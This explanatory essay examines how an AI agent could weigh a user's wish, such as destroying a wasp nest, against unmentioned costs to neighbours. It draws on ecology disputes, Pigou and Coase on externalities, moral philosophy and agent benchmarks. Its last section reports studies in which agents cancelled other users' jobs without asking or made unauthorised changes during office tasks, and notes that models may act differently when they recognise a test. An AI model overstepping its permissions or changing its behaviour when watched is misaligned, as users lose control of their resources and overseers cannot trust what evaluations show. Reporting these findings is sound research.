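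These successes are also a biased sample. Governments pay for eradication when they expect large benefits, and afterwards they are more likely to count healthy cattle than to look for benefits that people lost. Researchers would need something like a random sample of removals, including unremarkable ones, to find out how often removal does harm. No such sample seems to exist, so the disasters and successes don't show how a typical request would turn out.

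### Do opossums eat thousands of ticks?

People who defend unpopular animals also make mistakes. A popular meme urges people to appreciate opossums because they supposedly eat thousands of ticks. According to Field & Stream's *New Study Says Possums Don't Like Eating Ticks*, PBS and the National Wildlife Federation, which also published Sumner's case for wasps, have made versions of this claim.

The number goes back to Keesing and colleagues. They caught opossums and five other kinds of animal, put 100 larval ticks on each one and counted the ticks that dropped off over four days. Only 3.5% of the ticks on opossums fed successfully, compared with almost half of those on mice. The researchers assumed that the animals had eaten or destroyed the missing ticks while grooming. Wild opossums carried an average of 199 larvae that had fed successfully, so the researchers worked backwards to estimate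 how many must have climbed aboard in a week:

*199 ÷ 0.035 ≈ 5,700*

They reported this as more than 5,500 and inferred that opossums ate nearly all of them.

Dividing by such a small number means that a small counting error can change the estimate a lot. If seven more ticks per opossum had still been feeding unseen in the fur, the success rate would have been 10.5% and the total would have fallen to about 1,900. The experiment used only four opossums, according to Cecilia Hennessy, a biologist who investigated the claim.

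For *Are Virginia opossums really ecological traps for ticks?*, Hennessy and Hild (2021) searched the stomachs of 32 opossums from central Illinois under a microscope and found no ticks. They also reviewed 23 earlier studies of what opossums eat, and none reported ticks. An opossum that ate 5,500 ticks a week would swallow nearly 800 a day, and that many would be hard to miss when searching its stomach.

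In OutdoorIllinois Journal's *Another Look at Debunking the Myth*, Hennessy suggests that the missing ticks were still on the animals. Opossums have a low body temperature, which slows a tick's feeding, and the researchers released them without combing their fur. But Keesing and colleagues reported that few ticks remained on any of the species after four days, which counts against her explanation. The Cary Institute, where they did the work, says in *Opossums* that the team searched droppings for ticks, although the paper's methods mention only an assumption about the missing ones. The weekly figure applies only to the peak season for larvae, so stomachs from other months wouldn't be a fair test of it.

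Counts of ticks on wild animals don't resolve the dispute. *Ecological relationships of Haemaphysalis longicornis Neumann with other tick species* reports that opossums on farms in eastern Tennessee carried an average of 12.9 ticks, and raccoons 164.3. Opossums may be better at removing ticks, or they may pick up fewer. On balance, the claim that opossums eat thousands of ticks is very doubtful, but they may well eat a few.

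Hennessy writes that people have started putting out food to attract opossums, a practice that also attracts raccoons, rats and coyotes and can spread disease. An agent that talked a user into keeping an opossum around for the neighbours' sake could make things worse for those neighbours.

### Sharks, rays and shellfish

Another mistaken claim led people to kill animals. In 2007, Myers and colleagues argued that overfishing of large sharks off the US East Coast had let cownose rays multiply, and that the rays then ate so many scallops and oysters that the fisheries collapsed. Ecologists call this a trophic cascade, in which a change in the number of predators affects their prey and then whatever the prey eats. Other researchers repeated the claim. For example, *Estimating the Potential Impacts of Large Mesopredators on Benthic Resources*, about eagle rays in Bermuda, treats the link from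 sharks to scallops as demonstrated. State fishery managers, seafood companies and some environmental groups promoted a new ray fishery with the slogan "Save the Bay, Eat a Ray".

*Critical assessment and ramifications of a purported marine trophic cascade* (Grubbs, Carlson and colleagues, 2016) checked each link in the chain against five requirements. Predator and prey numbers should change in opposite directions at the right time, the two should live in the same places, and the prey should breed quickly compared with the predators. The prey should also be a significant part of the predators' diet, and those predators should be the main thing killing them. The shark-ray link met one requirement, and the ray-shellfish link met two.

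The timing doesn't fit the theory, because oyster catches in Virginia and Maryland had reached record lows by the mid-1980s and rays didn't increase sharply until the 1990s. Sharks also rarely ate cownose rays, which studies had found in only 6 of 174 blacktip sharks and 2 of 608 sandbar sharks. A cownose ray takes seven or eight years to mature and then has one pup a year, so its numbers can't surge as the theory required, and the species is easy to overfish. Grubbs and colleagues attribute the oyster decline mainly to overharvesting, with pollution and disease holding back any recovery.

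The paper doesn't show that sharks are useless, and it acknowledges that large sharks have important roles. It adds that diversity and functional redundancy in the ocean may soften the effect of losing a predator. The trouble began when people used a plausible story about the value of sharks, an unpopular animal, to justify killing another animal.

### How much did wolves change Yellowstone?

The argument over Yellowstone National Park is harder to judge, because both sides agree that wolves matter but disagree about how much. People had killed off the park's wolves by the 1920s, and the Park Service released 41 in the mid-1990s. In the popular account, the wolves reduced elk numbers, which let willows and aspens grow back. Biology teachers around the world commonly use Yellowstone to introduce trophic cascades (Cockerill, 2026, *Yellowstone Wolves' Forest Revival Was Overstated, Scientists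 Say*).

The best evidence on willows comes from an experiment that Tom Hobbs, David Cooper and colleagues at Colorado State University began in 2001. They fenced eight plots to keep out browsing animals, built imitation beaver dams in some of the fenced and unfenced plots, and left other plots alone (DeLoss, 2024, *Apex predators not a quick fix for restoring ecosystems*). After 20 years, willows with both a fence and a dam were more than three times as tall as those with neither. Cooper told The Wildlife Society that a fence alone helped much less.

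The reason seems to be a lower water table. After the wolves disappeared, elk ate the willows, and beavers left for lack of food and building material. Without beaver dams, the streams cut deeper into the ground and the willows' roots could no longer reach the water. Wolves can reduce the number of elk, but they can't raise the water table. Bison, which also browse willows, multiplied as elk declined and took over the damage, an example of functional redundancy working against recovery. Wolves mostly leave bison alone because of their size.

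Ripple, Beschta and colleagues (2025), in *The strength of the Yellowstone trophic cascade after wolf reintroduction*, used the height measurements from the same project and reached a much more dramatic conclusion. Average willow height roughly doubled between 2001 and 2020, from 92 to 192 centimetres. They converted height in metres into crown volume, the space a plant's branches and leaves fill, in cubic metres:

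*ln(volume) = 3.2511 × ln(height) − 1.1763*

Under this formula, a willow that doubles in height has about 9.5 times the volume. Partly because volume grows so much faster than height, the average volume rose by about 1,500%, from 0.3 to 4.8 cubic metres.

In reply, MacNulty, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Flawed analysis invalidates claim of a strong Yellowstone trophic cascade*, call the formula circular because the researchers who devised it had calculated each plant's volume partly from its height. They are right that converting heights into volumes adds no new evidence that willows grew. But their objection goes a little too far, because having height on both sides would by itself give a multiplier of 1, and the actual 3.25 means that taller willows were also wider.

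Their other objections are stronger. Only 3 of the 22 plots measured in 2020 also had measurements from 2001, so part of the apparent growth could come from comparing different places. The formula also assumes rounded plants, but animals had browsed many of these into irregular shapes. And Ripple and colleagues credited wolves with most of the growth without properly accounting for hunters, who kill elk outside the park.

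Researchers have had a similar argument about aspens. Some earlier surveys measured only the five tallest young trees in a stand. MacNulty (2024), in *Non-random sampling measures the occurrence but not the strength*, argues that this method can show that some trees are recovering but exaggerates how well aspens are doing overall. Painter, Beschta and Ripple (2025), in *Changing aspen stand structure following large carnivore restoration in Yellowstone*, attribute a sustained fall in elk and new aspen growth to the return of large carnivores, and cite a 152-fold increase in sapling density. MacNulty, Brice and colleagues (2025), in *Overstating trophic cascade strength following large carnivore restoration in Yellowstone*, reply that the paper substantially overstates the cascade's strength because of flaws in method and interpretation.

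Niño (2026), in *Yellowstone wolves now number 84, three decades after 41*, reported in November that researchers still disagreed. Ripple calls the basic logic of the willow paper "solid" in *Did reintroducing Wolves to Yellowstone really cause an ecological cascade?*. Painter argues in Discover Wildlife's *They felt they’d been deceived* that wolves are needed to keep elk numbers low, though he thinks their contribution probably can't be separated from that of bears and cougars.

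Ripple and colleagues consider the damage from losing the wolves relatively settled, even though the recovery was weak. Hobbs thinks the damage was lasting enough that the main lesson is not to lose predators in the first place. An agent shouldn't assume that people can undo the harm of removing an animal by bringing it back later.

### What an agent can assume about an unfamiliar animal

If a user wants to get rid of an animal that the agent hasn't looked up, the agent can reasonably assume that the animal is useful to somebody, and that removing one nest or a few individuals of a common species will usually make little difference to other people. It has no good reason to assume that the difference is exactly zero or harmful on balance. These are inferences from the cases above, since no study has tested them on a representative set of requests.

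The agent should be more careful with specific claims. Many of the pages it has learned from probably repeat the opossum figure, so its repetition is weak evidence that it is right. A number based on measuring what happened when the animal disappeared deserves more trust than one extrapolated from a few captive animals.

The agent should be more concerned if the animal is rare locally or breeds slowly, as bats do. It should also be more concerned if so many live in one place that a single job would remove most of the local population, as can happen with a bat roost in an attic. The same applies if there is no good substitute for what the animal does, as with vultures, or if people may replace it with something harmful, such as insecticide.

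The agent can worry less about removing a common, fast-breeding animal with plenty of others nearby, or one whose benefits several other species also provide. The same applies to a wasp colony late in the season in a country with cold winters, because the colony will soon die anyway. If the animal causes serious disease or injury, removing it may help the neighbours as well as the user.

Location can reverse the answer. The common wasp is native to Britain but invasive and destructive in New Zealand, so an agent that has identified the species still needs to know which country the shed is in.

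## How can a cost to strangers be weighed against a user's wish?

To decide whether to have a wasp nest destroyed, an agent has to compare what the user would gain with the small benefit the nest probably brings the neighbours. Economists have argued about this kind of comparison for about a century, mostly using examples such as factory smoke and straying animals.

### Pigou's case for charging

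In *The Economics of Welfare*, the British economist Arthur Pigou gave everyday examples of what economists now call externalities. A householder who hangs a lamp by the front door also lights the street, but passers-by don't pay for it. A landowner who keeps game may let rabbits overrun the farm next door. People tend to do too little of what helps outsiders and too much of what harms them, because they mostly consider their own gains and losses. The parties to a contract can't solve this by rewriting it, since the effect falls on somebody else. Pigou therefore wanted the state to tax activities that harm outsiders and subsidize those that help them.

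Suppose each wasp nest is worth $30 a year to the neighbours. A $30 tax on removals would leave the decision with the user, so no official would have to judge each request. Someone who values a quiet shed at $200 would pay the tax, while someone who only slightly dislikes wasps might leave the nest alone. A $30 bounty for keeping a nest would affect the decision in the same way, because a user who destroyed the nest would give up $30, but the public would pay for it.

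Either method needs a figure for the harm. Faivre and Cen (2026) run into this problem in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* with data centres, which can raise electricity and water bills for people living nearby. Utilities already meter electricity and water, so a tax can be based on measured use, and Virginia lawmakers have approved a tax on data centres' electricity use. Working out how much of that electricity is for AI is much harder, and for wasps there is no metered quantity to start from.

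### Coase's reply

In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Ronald Coase (1960) argued that protecting B from harm by A also harms A, so the aim should be "to avoid the more serious harm". He objected that Pigou's followers had misunderstood this choice by asking how to stop A from harming B. In one of his examples, vibrations from a confectioner's machinery disturb a doctor next door. Stopping the machinery would help the doctor and hurt the confectioner, so the question is whether the extra doctoring is worth the lost confectionery.

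The nest fits this description, since the gardener may lose some cabbages if it goes and the user may get stung if it stays. Whether removing it counts as harming the neighbours or as ending a free favour depends on whether they were entitled to the wasps. Coase noticed a similar ambiguity in Pigou, who had listed preventing factory smoke among the unpaid services. That implies paying factories to stop emitting smoke, whereas most later economists would have taxed the smoke.

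Coase's best-known argument is that if people can bargain freely, legal liability affects who pays for a harm but not whether the activity causing it goes ahead. Suppose a rancher's cattle stray onto a farm, and adding a third steer to the herd would destroy another $3 of crops. If the rancher is liable, the third steer costs him $3 in damages. If he isn't, the farmer would pay him up to $3 not to keep it, so keeping it still costs him $3 he could have had. Either way, he keeps the steer only if it is worth more than $3 to him.

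The same reasoning applies to the nest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that removal is worth $100 to the user after the pest controller's fee, and that the wasps are worth $30 to all the neighbours together. If the user has the right to destroy the nest, the neighbours won't offer enough to save it. If the neighbours have a right to the wasps, the user can buy their consent for, say, $50, so the nest is still removed. If the wasps were worth $150 to the neighbours, the nest would stay in both cases, but the user would be paid for putting up with it only if the user had the right to destroy it.

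In practice, this bargaining doesn't happen. Coase says a bargain requires finding the people to deal with, telling them what is on offer, negotiating, drawing up a contract and checking that everyone keeps to it. The neighbours don't know about the nest and couldn't say what it is worth to them, and organising them would cost more than $30. Since it is the user's shed, the nest goes if the user wants it gone, even when keeping it would be better overall.

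An agent could try to estimate what the neighbours and the user would have agreed to if bargaining were easy. This is an inference from Coase's argument, which was about markets, firms and governments. It also leaves out the payment the neighbours would have made to the user. If an agent persuades the user to keep a nest worth $150 to other people, the neighbours get the pest control and the user gets stung without compensation. Even if the calculation can show that keeping the nest is better overall, it can't show that this particular user should bear the harm. Pigou's bounty would compensate the user, but an agent normally has no bounty to offer.

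### Do the law and prices already count the cost?

If a government already taxes a pesticide or bans its use near flowers, an agent that counts the full damage to bees may count some of it twice. The user pays for part of the harm through the tax, or the ban prevents part of it. The agent should count only the rest.

The law probably leaves nearly all of the harm from lost wasps uncorrected. It has dealt with animals that cross boundaries for centuries, but usually because they do damage. In an English case of 1597, a landowner sued a neighbour whose rabbits had eaten his corn, but he lost because nobody owns a wild rabbit. Coase contrasts this with a later case in which the court held that it could stop someone from keeping a manure heap whose flies infested the house next door, without asking who owned the flies. He disliked any rule that made the person harbouring the animals always liable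 or never liable, and preferred the ordinary law of nuisance, which lets a court weigh an activity's usefulness against its harm. In both cases the neighbour complained about animals arriving, whereas the gardener would be complaining that useful ones had gone, and it is hard to see whom he could sue.

The absence of a law is still some evidence. Regulation has costs of its own, and Coase thought that doing nothing was commonly the best response to a harmful effect. A legislature that considered wasps might well decide to leave householders alone. But legislators may never have considered wasps, and a harm too small to justify inspectors and paperwork could still justify a few seconds of an agent's time.

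Coase warned that general regulations have to cover a wide variety of cases, so officials will sometimes enforce them where they are clearly inappropriate. An agent that gives everyone the same answer about wasps has the same problem, although an agent can ask the user a question first.

### The user's gain against the expected harm

Coase's comparison can be written as a rough test for the nest:

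*G > p × H × r*

On the left, *G* is the user's gain from destroying the nest compared with the next-best option. On the right, *p* is the probability that removing the nest harms other people, *H* is the size of that harm over a year, and *r* adjusts for how long the harm lasts. If *G* is larger than the right side, destroying the nest is better overall. Neither Pigou nor Coase wrote this formula, and its reliability depends on how accurate the guesses for these values are.

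*H* is the net figure for everyone except the user, so it includes any benefit to the allergic neighbour. It should also be no larger than the cost of the cheapest precaution other people could reasonably take. If the gardener can protect the cabbages with $10 of netting, losing the wasps should count as a loss of at most $10, even if $200 of cabbages would be ruined without the netting.

The most important part of the test is the comparison with the next-best option. Suppose that the user wants to mow the lawn without getting stung and values a wasp-free shed at $250. The pest controller charges $100, which leaves a gain of $150. But the user could also borrow a mower and keep the shed shut until the colony dies in the autumn, which the user would value at $140. *G* is therefore $150 − $140 = $10. If removing the nest has a 10% chance of causing $200 of damage to nearby gardens, and the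 damage lasts a year, the expected harm is $20, so keeping the nest is slightly better.

Now suppose the user has a child who is allergic to stings and plays next to the shed. Keeping the shed shut doesn't protect the child, so *G* could be thousands of dollars. The expected harm to the gardens is still $20, so the nest should be removed.

The agent often won't need to know what wasps are worth. If the user would be just as happy with an option that leaves the nest alone, *G* is zero, and any net harm to the neighbours is enough to favour that option. If the user has an urgent need and no good alternative, no plausible value for one nest will outweigh that need. The value of the wasps affects the decision only in cases between these two.

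In an example from Coase, a cheaper alternative changes the answer. A factory's smoke does $100 of damage a year. A device to prevent the smoke costs $90, but the people affected could avoid the damage by moving, at a cost equivalent to $40 a year. A $100 tax on the smoke would make the factory buy the device, even though moving would solve the problem for $50 less. Anyone who looks only at the factory's options will miss this, just as an agent that looks only for pest controllers will miss the option of borrowing a mower.

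Choosing the poison is usually the easiest part. Suppose one pest controller sprays the whole flower bed for $85 and another treats only the nest for $100. The agent has to compare the $15 saved by spraying with the chance of killing the neighbour's bees, which it can do without having any view on wasps.

Reversibility is harder to quantify. A simple approach is to let *r* be roughly the number of years the harm lasts. For a wasp colony that the first frosts would soon kill anyway, *r* could be well below 1. For the last bat roost in a district, it could be 20 or more, because bats breed slowly. An agent that is unsure also has a reason to wait, because the user can still destroy a nest next week but can't bring it back once it's destroyed. Harms to the user should be weighted by reversibility too, since a fatal sting can't be undone either.

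### The agent doesn't know the neighbourhood

An agent doesn't know who grows cabbages, how many other nests there are or which birds would eat the caterpillars instead. Coase raised a similar objection to a perfectly designed smoke tax. The tax would require detailed knowledge of individual preferences, and he couldn't imagine how anyone would assemble the data.

This is a good reason to distrust a precise answer, but not to set the harm to zero, which is also a guess. The agent can try a low estimate and a high one. If the expected harm is between $1 and $40 and the user gains $500, the nest should be removed under either estimate. If the user gains $10, the answer depends on the estimate, so it is worth finding out more. The user can often supply the missing fact, such as whether the neighbors keep bees.

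The user also knows much more than the agent about *G*. A shut shed might seem like a minor inconvenience to an agent but be a serious problem for someone who works in it every day. An agent that guesses the value of the alternative without asking could easily persuade itself to keep the nest.

None of an agent's users know how many nests it has had destroyed in the area, but the company that runs it may, and this number can matter a great deal.

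### One removal and 280,000 removals

Suppose that wasps in some region provide pest control worth $50 million a year, and that this service would collapse completely if people destroyed more than 200,000 nests in a year. Suppose also that people now destroy 20,000 nests a year. (A real decline would probably be more gradual, because other predators would take over some of the work.)

A popular agent then starts to treat every complaint about wasps as a request to book a pest controller. Removals rise to 300,000 and the service collapses. The agent's default added 280,000 removals, so the cost of each added removal is:

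*$50,000,000 ÷ 280,000 ≈ $179*

If each extra removal is worth an average of $40 more to users than their next-best option, users gain $11.2 million and other people lose $50 million, so the default is a bad one. If the average is $300, users gain $84 million, and the default does more good than harm even though the region loses its pest control.

Yet no single removal costs $179:

| Nests other people destroy that year | Cost of destroying one more |
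|---|---|
| 20,000 | $0 |
| 200,000 | $50 million |
| 299,999 | $0 |

The marginal effect of one more nest was zero before the agent changed its default, and still zero afterwards because the service had already collapsed. Each of the 300,000 users could truthfully say that keeping their own nest would have left the region no better off. The $50 million is a policy effect, the combined difference an agent makes by giving everyone the same answer.

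An agent that checked the cost of each of the 280,000 removals separately would find zero almost every time, yet together the removals would destroy the service. But counting $179 against each request would also be a mistake, because the region could absorb 180,000 of the extra removals at no cost to anyone. Only 100,000 users would have to do something else, and it makes sense to steer those with the least to gain towards an alternative. Even if the average gain is $300, these users would give up at most $30 million in total, and the region would keep its $50 million. A default that first offers a borrowed mower, and books the pest controller for anyone who still wants one, could therefore do better than always booking one or never booking one.

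### Does a negligible act matter?

Philosophers have long argued about acts like these, which do serious harm in large numbers but apparently none individually. The argument began as a problem for consequentialism, the view that an act's consequences make it right or wrong. If keeping one nest would change nothing, a consequentialist seems to have no reason to object to destroying it.

Parfit (1984) discusses this kind of reasoning in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*. One mistake is to ignore very small chances. A nuclear engineer would be reckless to ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing somebody, even though such a chance may not be worth considering elsewhere. Each of a reactor's many components could fail on any day, and there are many reactors, so people will soon have run the risk a million times. Parfit concludes that tiny chances matter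 when they affect a great many people or when people take them a great many times. An agent that handles the same request a million times would likewise be reckless to ignore such a chance, even if an individual user would not be.

Another mistake is to ignore effects that nobody can notice. Parfit imagines a thousand wounded men in a desert and a thousand people who each have a pint of water. If these people pour their water into a cart and share it among the men, each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, too little for him to notice. It would be absurd to conclude that nobody has a reason to pour. The gardener is in a similar position with caterpillars, since one more bite out of a cabbage may be impossible to notice.

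Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, tries to solve the problem by looking at the chance that an act triggers the harm. His main example is a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever 25 have sold. Most purchases make no difference to the order, but a customer who doesn't know the day's sales has about a 1 in 25 chance of making the difference for 25 chickens:

*1/25 × 25 chickens = 1 chicken*

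So the expected effect of buying a chicken is that one more chicken is raised and killed, just as if the butcher ordered chickens one at a time. Kagan also describes a case that closely resembles the wasp example, a fishing village where each person can take one extra fish without harm until the population crashes at some unknown point.

Kagan allows an exception for a customer who somehow knows that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens that day. Buying the 67th would then make no difference, so a consequentialist would not object to it. Kagan thinks people would rarely know this much.

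Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, replies that people often know enough to tell that one purchase is very unlikely to change production. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. Kagan's method would suggest that buying one T-shirt causes, on average, about one more to be printed. But anyone who knows Richard's sales history can see that the chance of being the customer who pushes sales past 18,000 is almost zero. That chance depends on how far current sales are from the tipping point, and Budolfson argues that real supply chains have similar buffers, such as meat that shops throw out or sell for dog food.

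He is right that the average effect and the expected effect of one more act can be very different. The wasp example shows how much depends on what people know:

- If other people's removals are almost certain to be between 15,000 and 25,000, the expected cost of one more is practically zero.
- If they could equally well be any number up to 300,000, the chance of tipping the balance is about 1 in 300,000, and the expected cost is about $167.
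- If they are equally likely to be any number between 190,000 and 210,000, the chance is about 1 in 20,000, and the expected cost is about $2,500.

Budolfson's argument can also make a single act look worse, because the average overstates the harm of an act far from the threshold and greatly understates the harm of one close to it.

Budolfson's conclusion seems more likely to be correct for one wasp nest, because wasps are common and breed fast, so most places are probably far from any collapse. The evidence is weaker than in the T-shirt case, though, because Richard knows his sales and his own rule, while nobody counts destroyed nests or knows where a threshold might be. Nobody manages the supply of wasps to keep a reserve either, as a butcher does with stock.

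The buffer of 180,000 nests protects a single user much better than it protects a company choosing a default. One removal barely reduces it, but an agent that adds 280,000 removals uses it all up.

### Should a user pay for what other users do?

The last objection is about fairness. If a user's own nest makes no difference to anybody, it seems wrong for an agent to treat the request as costing $179 because many strangers also dislike wasps.

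For a single request, the objection is correct. Parfit calls dividing the total harm equally among everyone involved the share-of-the-total view, and he rejects it. Kagan adapts an example of Parfit's to show why. Five people save 25 lives, but four would have been enough. If each could claim credit for five lives, the fifth person would be justified in joining the others instead of saving someone else who would otherwise die. That is clearly wrong, because the fifth person's help added nothing. Assigning an equal share of the blame for the wasps is misleading for the same reason.

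In 1984 Parfit thought people should sometimes consider what they do together, not only what each does alone. He gave up this view in his draft paper *What We Together Do* (1988), where he argues that each person need only ask which act has the best expected results, given what other people are likely to do. He says that asking "What if everyone did that?" can be disastrous if not everyone will in fact do it.

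The draft also distinguishes between asking what I should do and asking what we should do, which helps with AI agents, although Parfit wasn't writing about them. When I ask what I should do, your behaviour is part of the circumstances, but when I ask what we should do, it is one of the things we are deciding. For a user with one nest, the other 299,999 removals are circumstances, while for the company that sets the default, 280,000 of them are part of the decision. So even if the company follows Parfit's later advice and looks only at the results of its own act, it still has to count the whole $50 million.

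This suggests judging a user's request by its marginal effect and the default by its policy effect. The company, not the user, is responsible for the $179. A user may still notice the consequences, for example when the agent offers to find a mower before it offers a pest controller, but that takes a few seconds and doesn't accuse them of anything. Whether the agent may act against the user's wishes based on its own weighing is a separate question about deference.

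The case is different when removals are already close to the 200,000 threshold, because the expected harm from removing one more nest is then high. It is high because of what other people have done, but it is still the effect of the user's own removal. In the same way, a driver who joins a crowded road adds more delay than one who joins an empty road.

The company's position is also less clear if it has competitors. Suppose that five companies' agents each add 56,000 removals, for the same total of 300,000. If one company changes its default, removals fall to 244,000 and the service still collapses. Each company can therefore say, as the users did, that its own choice made no difference. If any two of them change, removals fall to 188,000 and the service survives.

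Kagan's method works better here than it does for one nest, because the chance of making the difference is no longer tiny. A company's default makes the difference if exactly three of the other four companies have the same default. If each of those four is equally likely to have it or not, the chance is one in four, and the default's expected cost to other people is $12.5 million. But if the company knows that all four have already adopted the default, the expected cost of joining them is zero, and by its own calculation the company has no reason to hold back.

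At that point, the companies would need to agree on a default or a government would have to set a limit. Coase thought regulation was most likely to be worth its cost when a harm affects many people, since they can't easily bargain with one another. Pigou was more confident about this, and compared leaving a town to separate builders with having a different artist paint each square inch of a picture.

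## Do agents notice costs that nobody mentions, and can they be trained to?

An agent can weigh the user's gain against harm to other people only if it realises that other people are affected. A user who wants a wasp nest destroyed won't mention the cabbages a few gardens away, so the agent has to think of them itself. The closest evidence on whether agents do this comes from travel bookings. Since at least 2016, researchers have also been looking for ways to train agents to avoid harmful side effects, meaning changes they cause that aren't part of the goal they were given.

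### Booking a bullfight

*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested ten AI models as travel agents. In the test, called Travel Agent Compassion, a model can search a catalogue, check details and buy tickets. The user names a destination and enthusiastically describes an experience, but never mentions animal welfare. In Seville, for example, the user wants an authentic cultural spectacle, and the catalogue lists a bullfight, a tour of a farm that breeds fighting bulls, and five options that harm no animals, such as a flamenco show.

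The researchers wrote 13 scenarios of this kind, including elephant rides, marine parks and horse races. They tested each scenario in its original form, with the prices swapped, with the ratings swapped and with the list reversed, in case a model was just choosing the cheapest or first option. They gave each model all 52 prompts three times. A model scored a point whenever it bought a harmless option or refused to buy anything.

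On average, 65% of the options were harmless, so an agent choosing at random would score 65%. No model beat that, though Claude Opus 4.8 came closest with 64.7%. The other nine scored significantly lower, and GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 did worst, at 19%.

The comparison with random choice makes the models look worse than they were, because the researchers wrote the harmful option to match the request best. An agent that always picked the best match and never considered animals would score about 0%, so a score of 19% isn't evidence that a model prefers cruelty. Human travel agents might not do better. Brazilek and colleagues plan to test this, and they treat the 65% only as a reference point.

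A second version of the test changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model before the user says anything. The model had originally worked for a neutral booking service, and now it worked for a fictional travel company that favoured experiences good for "the people, animals, and places" involved. The new prompt didn't mention bullfights or tell the model which option to choose, but scores rose by 17 to 77 percentage points, with an average gain of 48. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 94%, while GPT-4.1 gained the least and scored only 54%.

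Most of the models could evidently recognise and avoid a harmful booking, but usually didn't unless the company had said it cared. Brazilek and colleagues point out that the gains may partly reflect how well a model follows instructions in general. That hardly matters to a company running an agent, since a sentence or two in the system prompt could change many bookings whatever the reason. A sentence about neighbours might also help with wasp nests, although nobody seems to have tried it.

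Models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test. Another AI model searched all 3,120 transcripts for signs of such recognition and found none, but it looked only for clear statements in the text. The researchers think capable models probably notice that the catalogue is artificial in at least some runs.

### From bullfights to wasp nests

The test is about the welfare of animals used in tourism, whereas the gardener with the cabbages is a person who loses a benefit. An agent could pass by avoiding harm to bulls without considering who else a booking affects. Every scenario involves mammals or birds, so the results also don't show how much weight the models give to insects. The researchers decided themselves which experiences were harmful, including some that reasonable people disagree about, such as camel treks. No independent experts have checked their classifications yet.

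Another difference is that the user in Seville didn't ask for a bullfight. The agent chose it as a way to satisfy a vague request, which makes it more like choosing a pest controller who sprays the neighbour's flower bed than like destroying a nest that the user has pointed out. An agent that overlooks a harm when it has five harmless alternatives in front of it seems even less likely to notice one that follows directly from the user's instructions. (Whether an agent should steer bookings at all is disputed, and depends on how far it should defer to its user.)

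The average scores don't show how much the results varied by activity. Together, the ten models avoided a swim with captive dolphins in 83% of their Hawaii bookings, but avoided a marine park in only 1% of their Orlando bookings. They avoided elephant rides in 45% of their Thailand bookings and camel rides in 2% of their Morocco bookings.

Brazilek and colleagues thought models might avoid the activities that people most often criticise. They used Google searches, news articles and Wikipedia to estimate how much of the public discussion of each activity was about animal welfare. The correlation between this measure and the models' scores was 0.58, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings match perfectly. With only 13 scenarios, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to almost 0.9.

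The total amount of criticism was a weaker predictor, with a correlation of 0.30, which is too small to distinguish from zero in such a small sample. Marine parks and the Melbourne Cup, a famous Australian horse race, attract plenty of criticism but even more interest from people who want to go. The researchers conclude that the share of discussion devoted to welfare matters more than the total amount of criticism. That is plausible, but 13 scenarios are too few to establish that 0.58 is different from 0.30.

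If the pattern is real, agents may do worse with little-known ecological functions than they did with bullfights, though this is an inference because the test included no such functions. Hardly anyone campaigns for wasps' role in controlling caterpillars the way people campaign against bullfighting, and most writing about wasp nests in sheds is presumably about removing them. Agents would probably handle a request about bees in the shed more carefully than one about wasps.

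### When other people have agents too

The gardener might have an agent as well, but the two agents might not resolve the conflict well between them. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) examined cases where several people need the same limited resource. It compared a coordinator, a single agent serving everyone, with teams in which each person had their own agent. The study covered 77 scenarios in four settings: a budget for AI computing, a queue for merging code, a clinic's calendar and group bookings. The teams did worse than the coordinator in all four.

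In the computing scenarios, up to 16 researchers shared an overnight budget that was too small for all their jobs. A coordinator running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result. A team of Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30%, and a team without messaging achieved 7%. In the larger teams, many agents never did anything.

Agents built on GPT and Qwen models often cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without asking, while those built on Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually produced more valuable work than other runs of the same scenario, so getting the best total result partly conflicted with respecting everyone's interests, as it can with a wasp nest.

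The group bookings are closest to what a personal assistant does. In each scenario, people shared something like a food order or a holiday rental, and one of them made a specific request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

Part of the problem was timing. In at least 94% of the completed team runs, somebody had told the agent that placed the order about the request. But the agent had seen the message by the time it ordered only 47% to 67% of the time, depending on the model. When it had, it honoured the request in 56% to 68% of runs, compared with 19% to 36% when it hadn't. Paliskara and colleagues then took runs in which Opus 5 had failed and blocked the checkout until the agent had read its messages. This fixed 73% of them, while running them again without the block fixed 46%.

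In the clinic scenarios, agents sometimes failed to act on information they already had. The calendar was full, so fitting in an urgent patient meant moving someone with a routine appointment. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, teams of Opus 5 agents often failed to book the patient in time. In 57% of those failures, the agent handling the case already had every relevant fact. Clearer instructions, including one to use information from another caller, raised the teams' success rate across all the clinic scenarios from about 70% to 95%, compared with the coordinator's 84%.

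The gardener is in a weaker position than anyone in these tests. The users in the tests had agents and had said what they wanted, but the gardener doesn't know the nest exists and so has no reason to send a message. An agent that read every message before acting would still find no objection from the gardener. The company running the agents might be able to coordinate, since it may see requests from a whole neighbourhood, but it wouldn't hear from the gardener either.

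### Tests that would come closer

No published study appears to test how AI agents handle requests about pest control or land management. The closest may be *Social Priors* (2026), which uses a simulated fishery to study how training affects cooperation. Five agents share a lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide how much to catch, and the remaining stock then doubles, up to a limit of 100 tons. They can therefore catch half the fish every month forever, but if they keep taking more, the stock shrinks. Replacing one of the five with an agent trained to be more or less cooperative changed the outcome for the whole group.

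The fishery tests whether agents can look after something they all depend on. Each agent's goal is to earn as much as possible over the long run, so protecting the lake is in its own interest. The user with the shed has no such incentive to protect wasps that mostly benefit other people's gardens.

Researchers have also measured side effects in office and coding work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. These changes were most common when instructions were ambiguous, but the rate was still 8.4% for traps without ambiguity. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for a completed task that also causes unintended damage, such as deleting unrelated files. The user may not look for the damage because the task appears to have gone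 well.

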